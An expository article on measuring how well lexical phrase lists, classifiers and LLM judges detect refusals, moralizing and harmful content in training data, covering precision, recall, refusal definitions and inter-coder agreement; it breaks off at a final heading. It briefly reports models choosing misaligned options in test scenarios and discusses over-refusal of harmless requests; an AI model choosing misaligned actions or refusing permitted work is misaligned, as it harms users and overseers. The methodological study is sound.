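# Measuring the validity of lexical filters for safety behaviours in training data

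## Safety behaviours in training data and the arithmetic of filtering them

A lexical filter is a rule that flags a text because it contains certain words or phrases. People who build datasets for language models use these filters to find examples where a model refuses a request, lectures the user or supplies something harmful, and they usually delete whatever is flagged. Trained classifiers and prompted language models can do the same job but require more computation. When documenting the cleaned dataset, people tend to assume that the flagged rows are the ones that contain the behaviour, but the two sets can differ a great deal. A filter can flag ordinary answers and miss refusals, and readers cannot detect either error from the number of rows removed.

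### Pretraining data and instruction-tuning data

A language model first learns from pretraining data, a large collection of web pages and other documents that teaches it to predict how a text continues. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public dataset from Essential AI, contains 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The model then learns to respond as an assistant from instruction-tuning data, a far smaller dataset in which each row pairs a request with an answer. OpenOrca, a public example, has 4,233,923 rows, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered tasks from an older collection. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then tuned them on 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 were safety examples.

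Refusals and moralizing occur in answers, so people look for them in instruction-tuning data. In a refusal, the model declines the request on grounds of policy, ethics or ability. Moralizing is moral judgement or instruction that the user did not ask for, and it can appear in an otherwise helpful answer. Web text mostly contains no assistant answers, and filters for it look for subjects and vocabulary, such as pornography, slurs or work with dangerous pathogens. Companies keep most of their instruction-tuning data private, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues noted in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), and little is known publicly about how many refusals it contains or what kinds.

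### Why a few rows matter

Small amounts of safety data can change a model's behaviour noticeably. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four open models without prior instruction tuning, each on 1,024 ordinary request-answer pairs and 256 safety examples. They kept the 256 safety requests the same but varied the answers. In one version, each answer opened with a stock refusal sentence and then gave a reason; in another, it gave only the reason. They then tested the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" On one such test set, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of requests after training on stock sentences with reasons, and with 71% after training on reasons alone. Safety declined only slightly, with compliance on two sets of harmful requests staying at 2% on one and rising from 2% to 6% on the other.

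This result may support using phrase lists, since the stock sentence caused much of the damage and is easy to search for. But the same experiment shows that a phrase list can miss refusals. When asked how to blow up a house, the model that had learned from reasons alone replied that this "is highly illegal and dangerous" and gave no instructions. A person would call that a refusal, but it contains neither "I'm sorry" nor "I cannot".

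Pretraining text also affects a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist, a lexical filter aimed at topics, to remove discussion of AI systems from their web text. It flagged 9.30% of the data. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the model trained on the unfiltered corpus chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered corpus. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the total, to the unfiltered corpus reduced the rate more than filtering did, to 9%.

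The case for filtering is strongest when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out proxy text for bioweapons knowledge, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. They suspect that filtering works less well on propensities, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained on detoxified text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful material in order to decline it. The distinction between knowledge and propensities is probably too sharp, since choosing a misaligned action is also a propensity and the blocklist did shift it. It is still a reason not to assume that deleting examples of a behaviour removes the behaviour from the model.

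### Who filters, and for what

Developers filter training data to remove hazards. Most frontier companies use at least basic filtering of pretraining data as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Hobbyists and some builders of open models instead delete refusals from instruction-tuning data because they want a model that refuses less. The best-known case is the phrase list that volunteers applied to the WizardLM dataset in 2023. On the benchmark in the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), which reflects this preference, a model earns points for answering 166 prompts that other models tend to refuse, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where it earns points for refusing.

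Researchers need to know what is in a corpus before they can experiment with it. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled every row of OpenOrca for noncompliance, the broader class of responses that do not deliver what the user asked for, whatever the reason. The labels are meant to let others mix in a known proportion of unanswered requests, remove such rows and observe the effect, or trace what a model learned from.

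These groups face different risks when they filter. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because a missed document could teach the model what they wanted to keep it from learning. A hobbyist who accidentally deletes a few thousand good answers loses useful training data and may never notice.

### Three kinds of filter

A lexical filter is a string search. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) filtered refusals out of model outputs by searching for phrases including "i cannot", "as an ai", "my purpose" and "i do not have". Many ordinary sentences contain "i do not have", so a match may not be a refusal. Blocklists for web text also search for strings, and some require a minimum number of matches. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged any web page that contained two or more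 of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The search runs on ordinary processors and is easy to split among many machines.

A classifier filter is a model trained on labelled examples to score texts, and it flags any text whose score passes a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 documents to re-examine pages that their blocklist had flagged. Most pages never reached the classifier, so it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Users can choose the threshold, and Rathi and Radford point out that lowering it catches more of the target but also produces more wrong flags. Many users keep the tool's default setting. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) did so when comparing two published classifiers with two word lists.

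An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions for labelling. It can assess whether a response answers the request, which no string search can do. It is also slow, and its labels vary somewhat between runs. Glass and Miron ran their judge over OpenOrca five times, which took 21.2 million classifications, 15.19 billion tokens and 101 hours of active running. Each pass marked between 2.7% and 3.2% of the rows as noncompliant, but only 1.28% of rows received that label in all five passes.

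Developers still use cheaper tools largely to save money and computing time. In the tests for *Essential-Web v1.0*, a prompted model with 32 billion parameters labelled 1.4 documents per second on each graphics processor (GPU), while a small classifier trained on its labels processed 70. Labelling the whole dataset took about 90,000 GPU-hours with the classifier and would have taken about 4.7 million with the larger model. Human labels cost even more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 items for $416, and GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. Some developers find even small language models too slow for testing many filter settings. For *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), researchers trained a still smaller classifier that could score a new setting within hours instead of days, with a loss of 7.5% in accuracy.

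Cost is a much weaker reason to use phrase lists on instruction-tuning data. A judge can check a few million rows, as OpenOrca shows, and a person can check a sample of a few hundred in a week. Phrase lists are still used there, however. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used keyword patterns on post-training data to find responses that promoted nationalistic narratives.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

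A dataset might have 100,000 rows, of which 1,300 are refusals, and a filter might flag 90% of the refusals and wrongly flag 2% of the other rows. Each row falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a refusal and whether the filter flags it.

| | Refusal | Not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,170 (true positives) | 1,974 (false positives) | 3,144 |
| **Retained** | 130 (false negatives) | 96,726 (true negatives) | 96,856 |
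| **Total** | 1,300 | 98,700 | 100,000 |

The columns depend on knowing which rows are refusals. In practice, people label a sample using written rules, and researchers often report the labellers' consistency as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

Prevalence, p, is the share of all rows that belong to the target class, here 1.3%. Recall, R, is the share of the target class that the filter flags, 90%. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of the remaining rows that it flags, 2%. Precision is the share of flagged rows that belong to the target class: 1,170 out of 3,144, or 37%. So 63% of the rows this filter deletes are ordinary data. That figure is much higher than the 2% false-positive rate because it is a share of the 3,144 flagged rows, while the false-positive rate is a share of all 98,700 rows that are not refusals.

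The general formula follows in three steps. In a dataset of N rows, pN belong to the target class, and the filter flags pRN of them. The other (1 − p)N rows do not belong, and the filter flags (1 − p)FN of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Precision therefore depends on the dataset as well as the filter. With the same recall and false-positive rate, this filter has 95% precision on a sample in which 30% of the answers are refusals, but only 4% on a corpus in which 0.1% are. A prevalence that low is realistic. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) estimated that explicit refusals make up roughly 0.1% of OpenOrca. Five judge passes agreed on 1.28% noncompliance in the same corpus, so prevalence differs by a factor of about thirteen depending on whether one counts explicit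 refusals or noncompliance.

WildGuard, a published moderation model that can detect refusals, shows how large the effect can be. In Glass and Miron's comparison, it found 96.8% of the rows that their judge had unanimously marked noncompliant, but its precision was only 19.5%. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, which would look respectable in most settings. Some of the apparent false positives may be real noncompliance that the judge missed, since the reference labels came from a model rather than a person. WildGuard's true precision could therefore be higher, but measuring how much higher would require human labels.

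### What the count of flagged rows leaves open

Dataset builders commonly report how many rows a filter removed. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023), for example, matched strings such as "As an AI" to remove refusals, and reported that this removed 1–2% of samples. The share of rows a filter flags equals pR + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of rows that contain the behaviour, R is the filter's recall and F is its false positive rate. Very different filters can flag the same share of rows, because p, R and F are all unknown. Each line below describes a filter that flags 3,144 rows out of 100,000.

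| Refusals in the data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1,170 | 1,974 | 130 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,300 | 390 | 2,754 | 910 | 12% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 3,144 | 0 | 856 | 100% | 79% |

The two kinds of error also shift the count in opposite directions, and which is larger can depend on where the answers came from. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a standard list of refusal openings with judged outcomes. The list put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, against a judged 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, against a judged 11.5%, because Opus 5 declines in a conversational way. GPT-5 mini refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 according to the list, but less than twice as often according to the judged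 outcomes. Many instruction-tuning datasets contain answers from several models, so one phrase list may remove too much from one part of a dataset and too little from another.

Published descriptions of filtering seldom give readers enough detail to check it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that the recent ones describe their filtering in very generic terms. The pattern continues in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose safety-filtering section mentions automated filtering of sexual content and personal information but names no tool and gives no error rate. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that rule-based filtering eliminated harmful content, among other things, in producing a set of 871,000 samples. A reader can safely conclude only that the rows matching some rule are gone. The same is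 true when a dataset card, the short description published with a dataset, includes the statement "refusals were removed".

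## Defining refusals, moralizing and harmful content

Calculating a filter's precision or recall requires deciding which rows belong to the target class, and published definitions of refusal differ on this. For example, one row in OpenOrca contains a question about Apple's battery replacement programme to be answered from a supplied text, and the response is "The context does not provide an answer to the question." The definition of refusal determines whether flagging this row counts as a true positive or a false positive.

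Von Recum and colleagues define a refusal as a response in which the model partly or completely declines the instruction. They exclude responses that fail to deliver without declining. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models decline unsafe requests, classifies responses by outcome alone. It counts a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, and as refusal otherwise. Glass and Miron label noncompliance, a wider class that includes requests nobody could have answered.

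### Borderline responses

"The passage does not say" is often the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. Glass and Miron still count it as noncompliance, because the requested content is missing, unless the request listed "not enough information" as an option. The same words can therefore get opposite labels depending on the request, so a phrase list that checks only the answer cannot apply the rule. Language models also have difficulty with this case. When Glass and Miron gave a second judge the same instructions, it agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of rows that their main judge had unanimously marked noncompliant, mostly because it accepted such answers as compliant.

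Von Recum and colleagues would call the response "I cannot browse the web" a refusal on grounds of ability. Glass and Miron call it noncompliance if nothing follows, and compliance if the model then answers anyway. Whether to delete such a row from the training data depends on the model being trained. If that model cannot browse either, the row teaches it to admit a limit, and removing many such rows may encourage it to make things up. If it can browse, the row teaches it something false about itself.

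The definitions mostly agree on how to classify a full answer that comes with a warning or apology. *SORRY-Bench* counts a response that opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" as fulfilment if real help follows, so a filter that flags the apology is wrong. Partial compliance is harder to classify. If a user asks for five jokes and gets four, with a polite objection to the fifth, the response is a refusal under Von Recum and colleagues' definition, which covers partial declining. Glass and Miron's codebook treats it as compliance because the model delivered the substance of the request.

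**A safe substitute for what was asked.** A user asks for an insulting limerick about a colleague and gets a friendly one. If the model says that it will not write the insulting version, all three definitions class the response as a refusal or as noncompliance. If it just writes the friendly limerick, von Recum and colleagues would class the response as a model failure rather than a refusal, whereas the *SORRY-Bench* rule makes it a refusal. Glass and Miron's coders would have to choose between a deflection, which is noncompliant, and an off-target attempt, which is compliant. Von Recum and colleagues do not apply their own rule strictly. In one of their examples, a developer has told a maths tutor not to give away solutions, and the tutor answers a demand for the solution with "Let's solve it step by step together." They list this as a refusal, though the tutor never explicitly declines.

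Suppose a user asks for a kidnapping scene for a novel, and the model writes one in which the villain says, "I'm sorry, I can't let you leave." The model has complied under every definition above, but a filter that matches the phrase "I'm sorry, I can't" would label the response a refusal.

### Why a model refuses

Coders who agree that a response is a refusal may still disagree about the reason for it. Von Recum and colleagues divide the reasons into "should not", where the model declines because of a rule or a possible harm, and "cannot", where it lacks the ability or the information. They built the categories below from earlier taxonomies and from refusals in public datasets. Most of the requests in the right-hand column are their own examples.

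| Branch | Category | A request that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The full text of a book, when the developer has forbidden it |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Tips for getting away with shoplifting |
| Should not | Information hazards | How to create a dangerous virus |
| Should not | Intellectual property | The lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | The mayor's personal phone number |
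| Should not | Not safe for work | Rap lyrics with a swear word in every line |
| Cannot | Modalities | A drawing of a cat, from a text-only model |
| Cannot | Skill level | 987654 multiplied by 123456 |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The winner of a championship held after training ended |
| Cannot | Unknown information | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| Cannot | Training data limits | The exact model number of a particular laptop |
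| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location given |
| Cannot | Missing identity | The model's favourite colour |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The name of the Pope of Maxvorstadt, a district of Munich |

That makes 14 categories, but the published list has 16 entries because it also includes "Not a Refusal" and an exception for transforming text that the user supplies, such as translating a question about buying cannabis into German. The categories overlap, and von Recum and colleagues gave up trying to prevent this. For example, a text-only model's refusal to draw a pornographic picture fits a category in each branch.

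To find examples, they first collected some refusals by hand and with a language model. They then computed an embedding for every row, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the embeddings of the known refusals. A language model checked the rows near that average, and those that passed joined the collection before the next round. This method finds refusals in wordings that no phrase list contains, but it favours rows that resemble the ones already found, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common refusals are or what share the search missed.

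The larger set has 8,650 examples, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o proposed a category for each example, and one of eight people checked and corrected it. The smaller set has 501 examples, which four people coded independently without seeing the model's suggestions. To make this set as varied as possible, von Recum and colleagues laid a grid over a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and sampled from each cell.

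Agreement on the smaller set was moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of Cohen's kappa) ranging from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of coders. All four coders chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more categories between them. Unusual examples are harder to code, so a random sample would probably have given higher agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because many models refuse in one short sentence, and the coder has to guess the reason from the request. These figures measure agreement on why a model refused, and coders may agree much more on whether it refused.

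Many of the responses appealed to ethics, and von Recum and colleagues considered making "Ethical Considerations" a separate category. They dropped it because these appeals mostly came with another reason, such as legality. That is sensible in a taxonomy of reasons, but it means the labels can't be used to count how often refusals included moralizing.

*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024), the paper behind the CoCoNot test set, starts instead from noncompliance, an idea Glass and Miron adopted for OpenOrca. Classifying responses as noncompliant regardless of the reason avoids much of the guesswork about motives. It also puts a refusal to help with a crime in the same class as a correct remark that a passage lacks the answer, and Glass and Miron warn that anyone who wants only safety refusals will have to sort the class further. Noncompliance is the better target for someone who wants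 every row to contain an answer. Someone who wants a model to refuse less needs the "should not" branch, because filtering out all noncompliance would also delete many honest answers.

### Moralizing

Moralizing, the unrequested moral judgement or instruction aimed at a user, is easy to confuse with refusals, disclaimers and safety advice. Suppose a user asks how to kill the moles in a lawn with gas cartridges. The response might contain any of these sentences:

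- "I can't help with that." This is a refusal.
- "Rules on mole control vary, so check yours." This is a disclaimer, which limits what the answer promises.
- "Keep the cartridges away from the house, because the gas is toxic." This is safety advice, which helps the user to avoid an injury.
- "Ask yourself whether a tidy lawn is worth an animal's life." This is moralizing.

If the user had asked whether killing moles is wrong, the last sentence would have been part of the answer. A filter that checks only responses cannot distinguish the two cases.

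Linguists have studied moralizing mainly in public debate. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) defines it as an argument that invokes moral values to justify a demand or a position, and applies this definition to German texts such as parliamentary debates and letters to the editor. Two of the passages mention child poverty. The first counts as moralizing because it attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty while spending on prestige projects, and calls for politicians to be held to account. The second does not count because it only reports that researchers collected data on child poverty. Every coded passage contained at least one word from a list of moral terms, but most were not moralizations.

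The reverse also happens. In 47% of the moralizations the demand was implicit, as when a writer complains that women still earn less than men and leaves the reader to conclude that this should change. According to the annotation guide in *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hate speech labelled for moral content, people often express moral concerns without using explicitly moral words.

Trained coders can apply such a definition fairly consistently, though they miss some cases. Two coders with a background in linguistics reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on whether a passage moralized, but when three experts rechecked test passages that the first round had marked as neutral, they found 278 more moralizations. The definition also needs changing before anyone uses it on assistant data, because it doesn't distinguish invited moral judgements from uninvited ones. Becker and colleagues didn't need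 that distinction for letters to the editor, which nobody requests, but it is essential for an assistant's answers.

Another difficulty is that most dataset labels apply to a whole row. An answer about moles might have twenty sentences, one of which moralizes. A dataset that labels only "refusal" or "noncompliance" would count this row as good, and Glass and Miron's codebook explicitly treats moralizing followed by a genuine attempt as compliance. If the label is "contains moralizing", the row gets the same label as a long lecture with no answer in it, and deleting it loses nineteen useful sentences. If coders instead mark the moralizing sentence itself, much as Becker and colleagues marked the words and clauses that carried each value and demand, a dataset builder could cut that sentence and keep the rest.

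### Harmful content

The same harmful words can appear in an attack and in a report of the attack. Linguists distinguish between using words to say something and mentioning them, for instance to quote somebody else. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to counterspeech, which argues against hateful or false claims and often repeats them. For example, calling a vaccine dangerous is different from criticising somebody who called it dangerous. The language models they tested often missed the difference and wrongly flagged counterspeech as misinformation or hate speech. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

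A page can also discuss a dangerous subject without being harmful. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) label web pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic in five areas, including violence, illegal activities and self-harm. For example, they label clinical guidelines on eating disorders as Topical and a community that encourages anorexia as Toxic. Two experienced reviewers labelled 491 pages this way, with an agreement of 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha). Their automated classifiers had trouble with pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it.

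This choice greatly affects how much a filter should remove. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1–4.1% of the pages in large web corpora are Toxic and 3.4–10.6% are Topical. A builder who defines the target by subject aims to remove both groups.

Their labels depend heavily on intent, which is a poor guide when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. They class ethical hacking tutorials as Topical, although a tutorial written for defenders can also teach an attacker. For a filter that targets bioweapons knowledge, like O'Brien and colleagues', a neutrally worded laboratory protocol matters more than an angry post that contains no method.

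The novel's villain shows why the two distinctions have to stay separate. When the villain insults or threatens another character, the author is not threatening anybody, so there is good reason for a filter for abusive text to keep the page. Fiction doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between use and mention, however, because the character does use the words. If the villain recites working instructions for making a nerve agent, they are just as useful to a reader as they would be outside the novel, and a filter for hazardous knowledge should remove them.

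### Construct validity

Social scientists call something they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a construct, and the procedure they use to measure it an operationalization. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science. One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Matching "I cannot" is a similar operationalization of refusal. Matches are easy to count and related to refusal, but some responses that contain the phrase are not refusals, and some refusals do not contain it.

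Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a broad background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument, and the resulting measurements. For a refusal filter, these would be the everyday idea of refusing, the definition in a codebook, the phrase list, and the flagged rows. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Writing a phrase list without a codebook skips the precise definition in the same way.

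Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct, whereas reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. A phrase list is perfectly reliable because it flags the same rows every time, but those can be the wrong rows. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, associates poor reliability with random error and poor validity with systematic error. Running a judge five times, as Glass and Miron did, exposes random error, but if the judge misreads a certain type of answer on every pass, all five votes will agree on the wrong verdict.

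Jacobs and Wallach describe aspects of validity including content, convergent, discriminant and consequential validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on evaluating AI agents, also lists criterion validity. Each is a possible basis for testing a refusal filter.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Test for a refusal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | Does it catch refusals from every category in the codebook, including those with no apology? |
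| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Does it flag the same rows as a validated judge working from the same definition? |
| Discriminant | Does it stay clear of other constructs? | Does it leave alone full answers that apologise, warn or moralize? |
| Criterion | Does it match an accepted standard? | What are its precision and recall against human reference labels? |
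| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | How does a model trained on the filtered data behave, and what else did the filter remove? |

A measure can easily pass the convergent test because it shares a flaw with the measure it is compared to. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from any other tool that relies on arrests, and that this agreement would hide their shared weakness. Similarly, two phrase lists that both include "I cannot" will agree.

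Criterion validity is often impossible to establish in AI evaluation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits it because no accepted standard exists for the behaviours it covers. Refusal is easier to assess because a person can read a request and its response and decide whether the model refused. The labels still depend on the codebook. A filter could score well against noncompliance labels but be poor at finding safety refusals.

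In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked the models in a similar order. Refusal benchmarks often did not, and some of their correlations were close to zero or negative. Refusal did separate clearly from over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests, and models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. The low correlations are a good reason not to assume that two tools labelled "refusal detector" detect the same thing. They do not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because refusal may be several different behaviours under one name.

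Two benchmarks also tended to rank models alike when both used an LLM judge, and this shared method predicted similarity better than a shared subject did. These results concern rankings of models, not rows of training data, but the same effect could make agreement look better than it should when a builder checks one LLM judge against another.

Unclear definitions are common in the field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They advise researchers to write down what a concept includes and excludes, and to measure its parts separately. For example, someone filtering safety refusals out of training data could state that a silent substitution counts as a refusal, but that a warning before a full answer and the reply "the passage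 does not say" do not.

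## Human coding and how agreement is measured

Measuring a filter's precision and recall requires a standard to compare it against, and for refusals that standard is usually a set of labels made by human coders. The labelling method comes from content analysis, a branch of social science that turns texts into data. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on it, describes its aim as "replicable and valid inferences from texts". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) starts from this definition. Labels are replicable if other people following the same rules would produce the same ones. Coders can test this by labelling the same rows separately and measuring how often they agree.

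### From a draft codebook to frozen rules

A codebook for refusals contains a definition, the permitted labels, and a rule with an example for each kind of borderline response. Nakamura and colleagues wrote codebooks for 14 published political-science studies from a single template, which includes a description of the data, a definition of each category, classification rules and the exact wording of the labels. They advise researchers to apply a draft by hand to a small random sample and revise it wherever it is ambiguous. Someone coding OpenOrca, for example, would soon find the response "The passage does not say" and have to write a rule for it.

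Coders then practise on rows outside the final sample. This can be quick. Glass and Miron gave their second coder, a volunteer new to the project, a 15-minute session on the labelling platform and a codebook to study alone. Longer training tends to raise agreement, but sometimes it does so by passing on unwritten habits. Nakamura and colleagues did not let their coders discuss difficult cases, so that the coders knew only what was in the codebook. If two coders agree because of something they settled in a meeting, another team with the same codebook may not be able to reproduce their labels.

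At least two people then label the same rows, without seeing each other's labels or the filter's output. Double coding takes more work, so many projects do it for only part of the sample. Glass and Miron did it for 150 of 450 rows. The team calculates agreement from these independent labels before the coders discuss the rows they disagreed on or ask a third person to decide. Agreement calculated after the discussion would be close to perfect and would mean very little.

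If agreement is too low, the team revises the codebook and tries again on fresh rows, since the coders will remember the ones they argued about. Once agreement is good enough, the team should freeze the rules before anyone looks at the filter's errors. If a phrase list misses every silent substitution, such as a friendly limerick given to a user who asked for an insulting one, a builder who sees those errors could decide that silent substitutions don't count as refusals. That would raise the filter's recall without any change to the filter.

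### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is rare. Two people who each mark a random 2% of rows as refusals, without reading any of them, will agree on 96% of rows. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

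Suppose that two coders, A and B, label 200 answers.

| | B: refusal | B: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: refusal** | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| **A: not a refusal** | 16 | 130 | 146 |
| **Total** | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The coders agree on 50 + 130 = 180 answers, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. Coder A labels 27% of answers "refusal" and coder B labels 33%. If they chose labels independently at those rates, they would both choose "refusal" on 0.27 × 0.33 = 8.9% of answers and both choose "not a refusal" on 0.73 × 0.67 = 48.9%, which makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.578. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or 0.76, which means the coders achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

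Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, 20 answers out of 200, or 0.10. D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 400 differ. The pool has 120 "refusal" labels and 280 "not a refusal" labels, so D<sub>e</sub> is 2 × 120 × 280 / (400 × 399) = 0.421. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.421, which is also 0.76.

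Kappa and alpha will usually be close for two coders and a yes/no label. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, as *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) sets out, while alpha estimates it from the pooled labels. Alpha is also more flexible. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) gives the calculation for any number of coders, for rows that some coders skipped, and for numerical or ordered scales as well as categories.

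Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. Many papers instead use bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Both sets of cut-offs are conventions that don't account for the consequences of a wrong label or the rarity of the target, which has a large effect on kappa.

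### Why kappa falls when refusals are rare

Kappa can also compare a filter with human labels. A filter with 95% recall and 95% specificity (the share of non-refusals it correctly leaves unflagged) agrees with the human labels on 95% of rows, however common refusals are. If half the rows are refusals, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.90.

Now suppose that only 2% of rows are refusals. In 10,000 rows, the filter flags 190 of the 200 refusals and 490 of the 9,800 other rows, or 680 in total. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.068 + 0.98 × 0.932 = 0.915, because both the people and the filter label almost every row "not a refusal". The observed agreement of 0.95 is only slightly higher, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or 0.41. Alpha also falls to 0.41.

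Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox and argues for AC1, a coefficient proposed by Kilem Gwet. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of rows that the two labellers put in the target class. This term is small when q is close to 0 or 1, so AC1 stays high. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, also favoured AC1 after comparing the two on 67 patients in a study of personality disorders. Another remedy is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which for a yes/no label is 2p<sub>o</sub> − 1.

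A third option is to report agreement separately for each class. Agreement on refusals is twice the number of rows that both labellers call refusals, divided by the total number of refusal labels they assign. The table gives all these measures for the same filter at three levels of prevalence. Its last column is for a filter that never flags anything.

| | 50% refusals | 10% refusals | 2% refusals | 2% refusals, nothing flagged |
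|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on refusals | 95% | 79% | 43% | 0% |
| Agreement on other rows | 95% | 97% | 97% | 99% |

The last column shows a serious problem with using AC1 and PABAK to measure a filter, because both are higher for the useless filter than for the good one. Kappa is zero for the useless filter. Kappa is also low for the good filter at 2% prevalence, but someone about to delete the 680 rows it flags should see a low number, since only 190 of them are refusals, a precision of 28%.

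AC1 is easier to justify when measuring how well two people understood a codebook. Their skill does not change because the sample contains few refusals, and a kappa of 0.41 could make careful coders look unreliable. Even then, a high AC1 might only show that both coders can recognise an ordinary answer. Agreement on refusals is easier to interpret, but it does not correct for chance and is very unstable in small samples, since 150 random rows at 2% prevalence contain about three refusals. Publishing the four cells of the table is best, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

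Builders often avoid the shortage of refusals by including more of them in the sample, which raises kappa. Glass and Miron's judge had a kappa of 0.84 against human labels in such a sample, but 0.44 after they reweighted the sample to match the proportions of the corpus. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, reported both PABAK and kappa for a model that finds mentions of specific drugs in child welfare records. The two were close, which they took as a sign that prevalence had not distorted the results. But for each drug category they had chosen 100 records that the model marked positive, so the comparison is weak evidence of what kappa would be across all the records.

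### Agreement and validity

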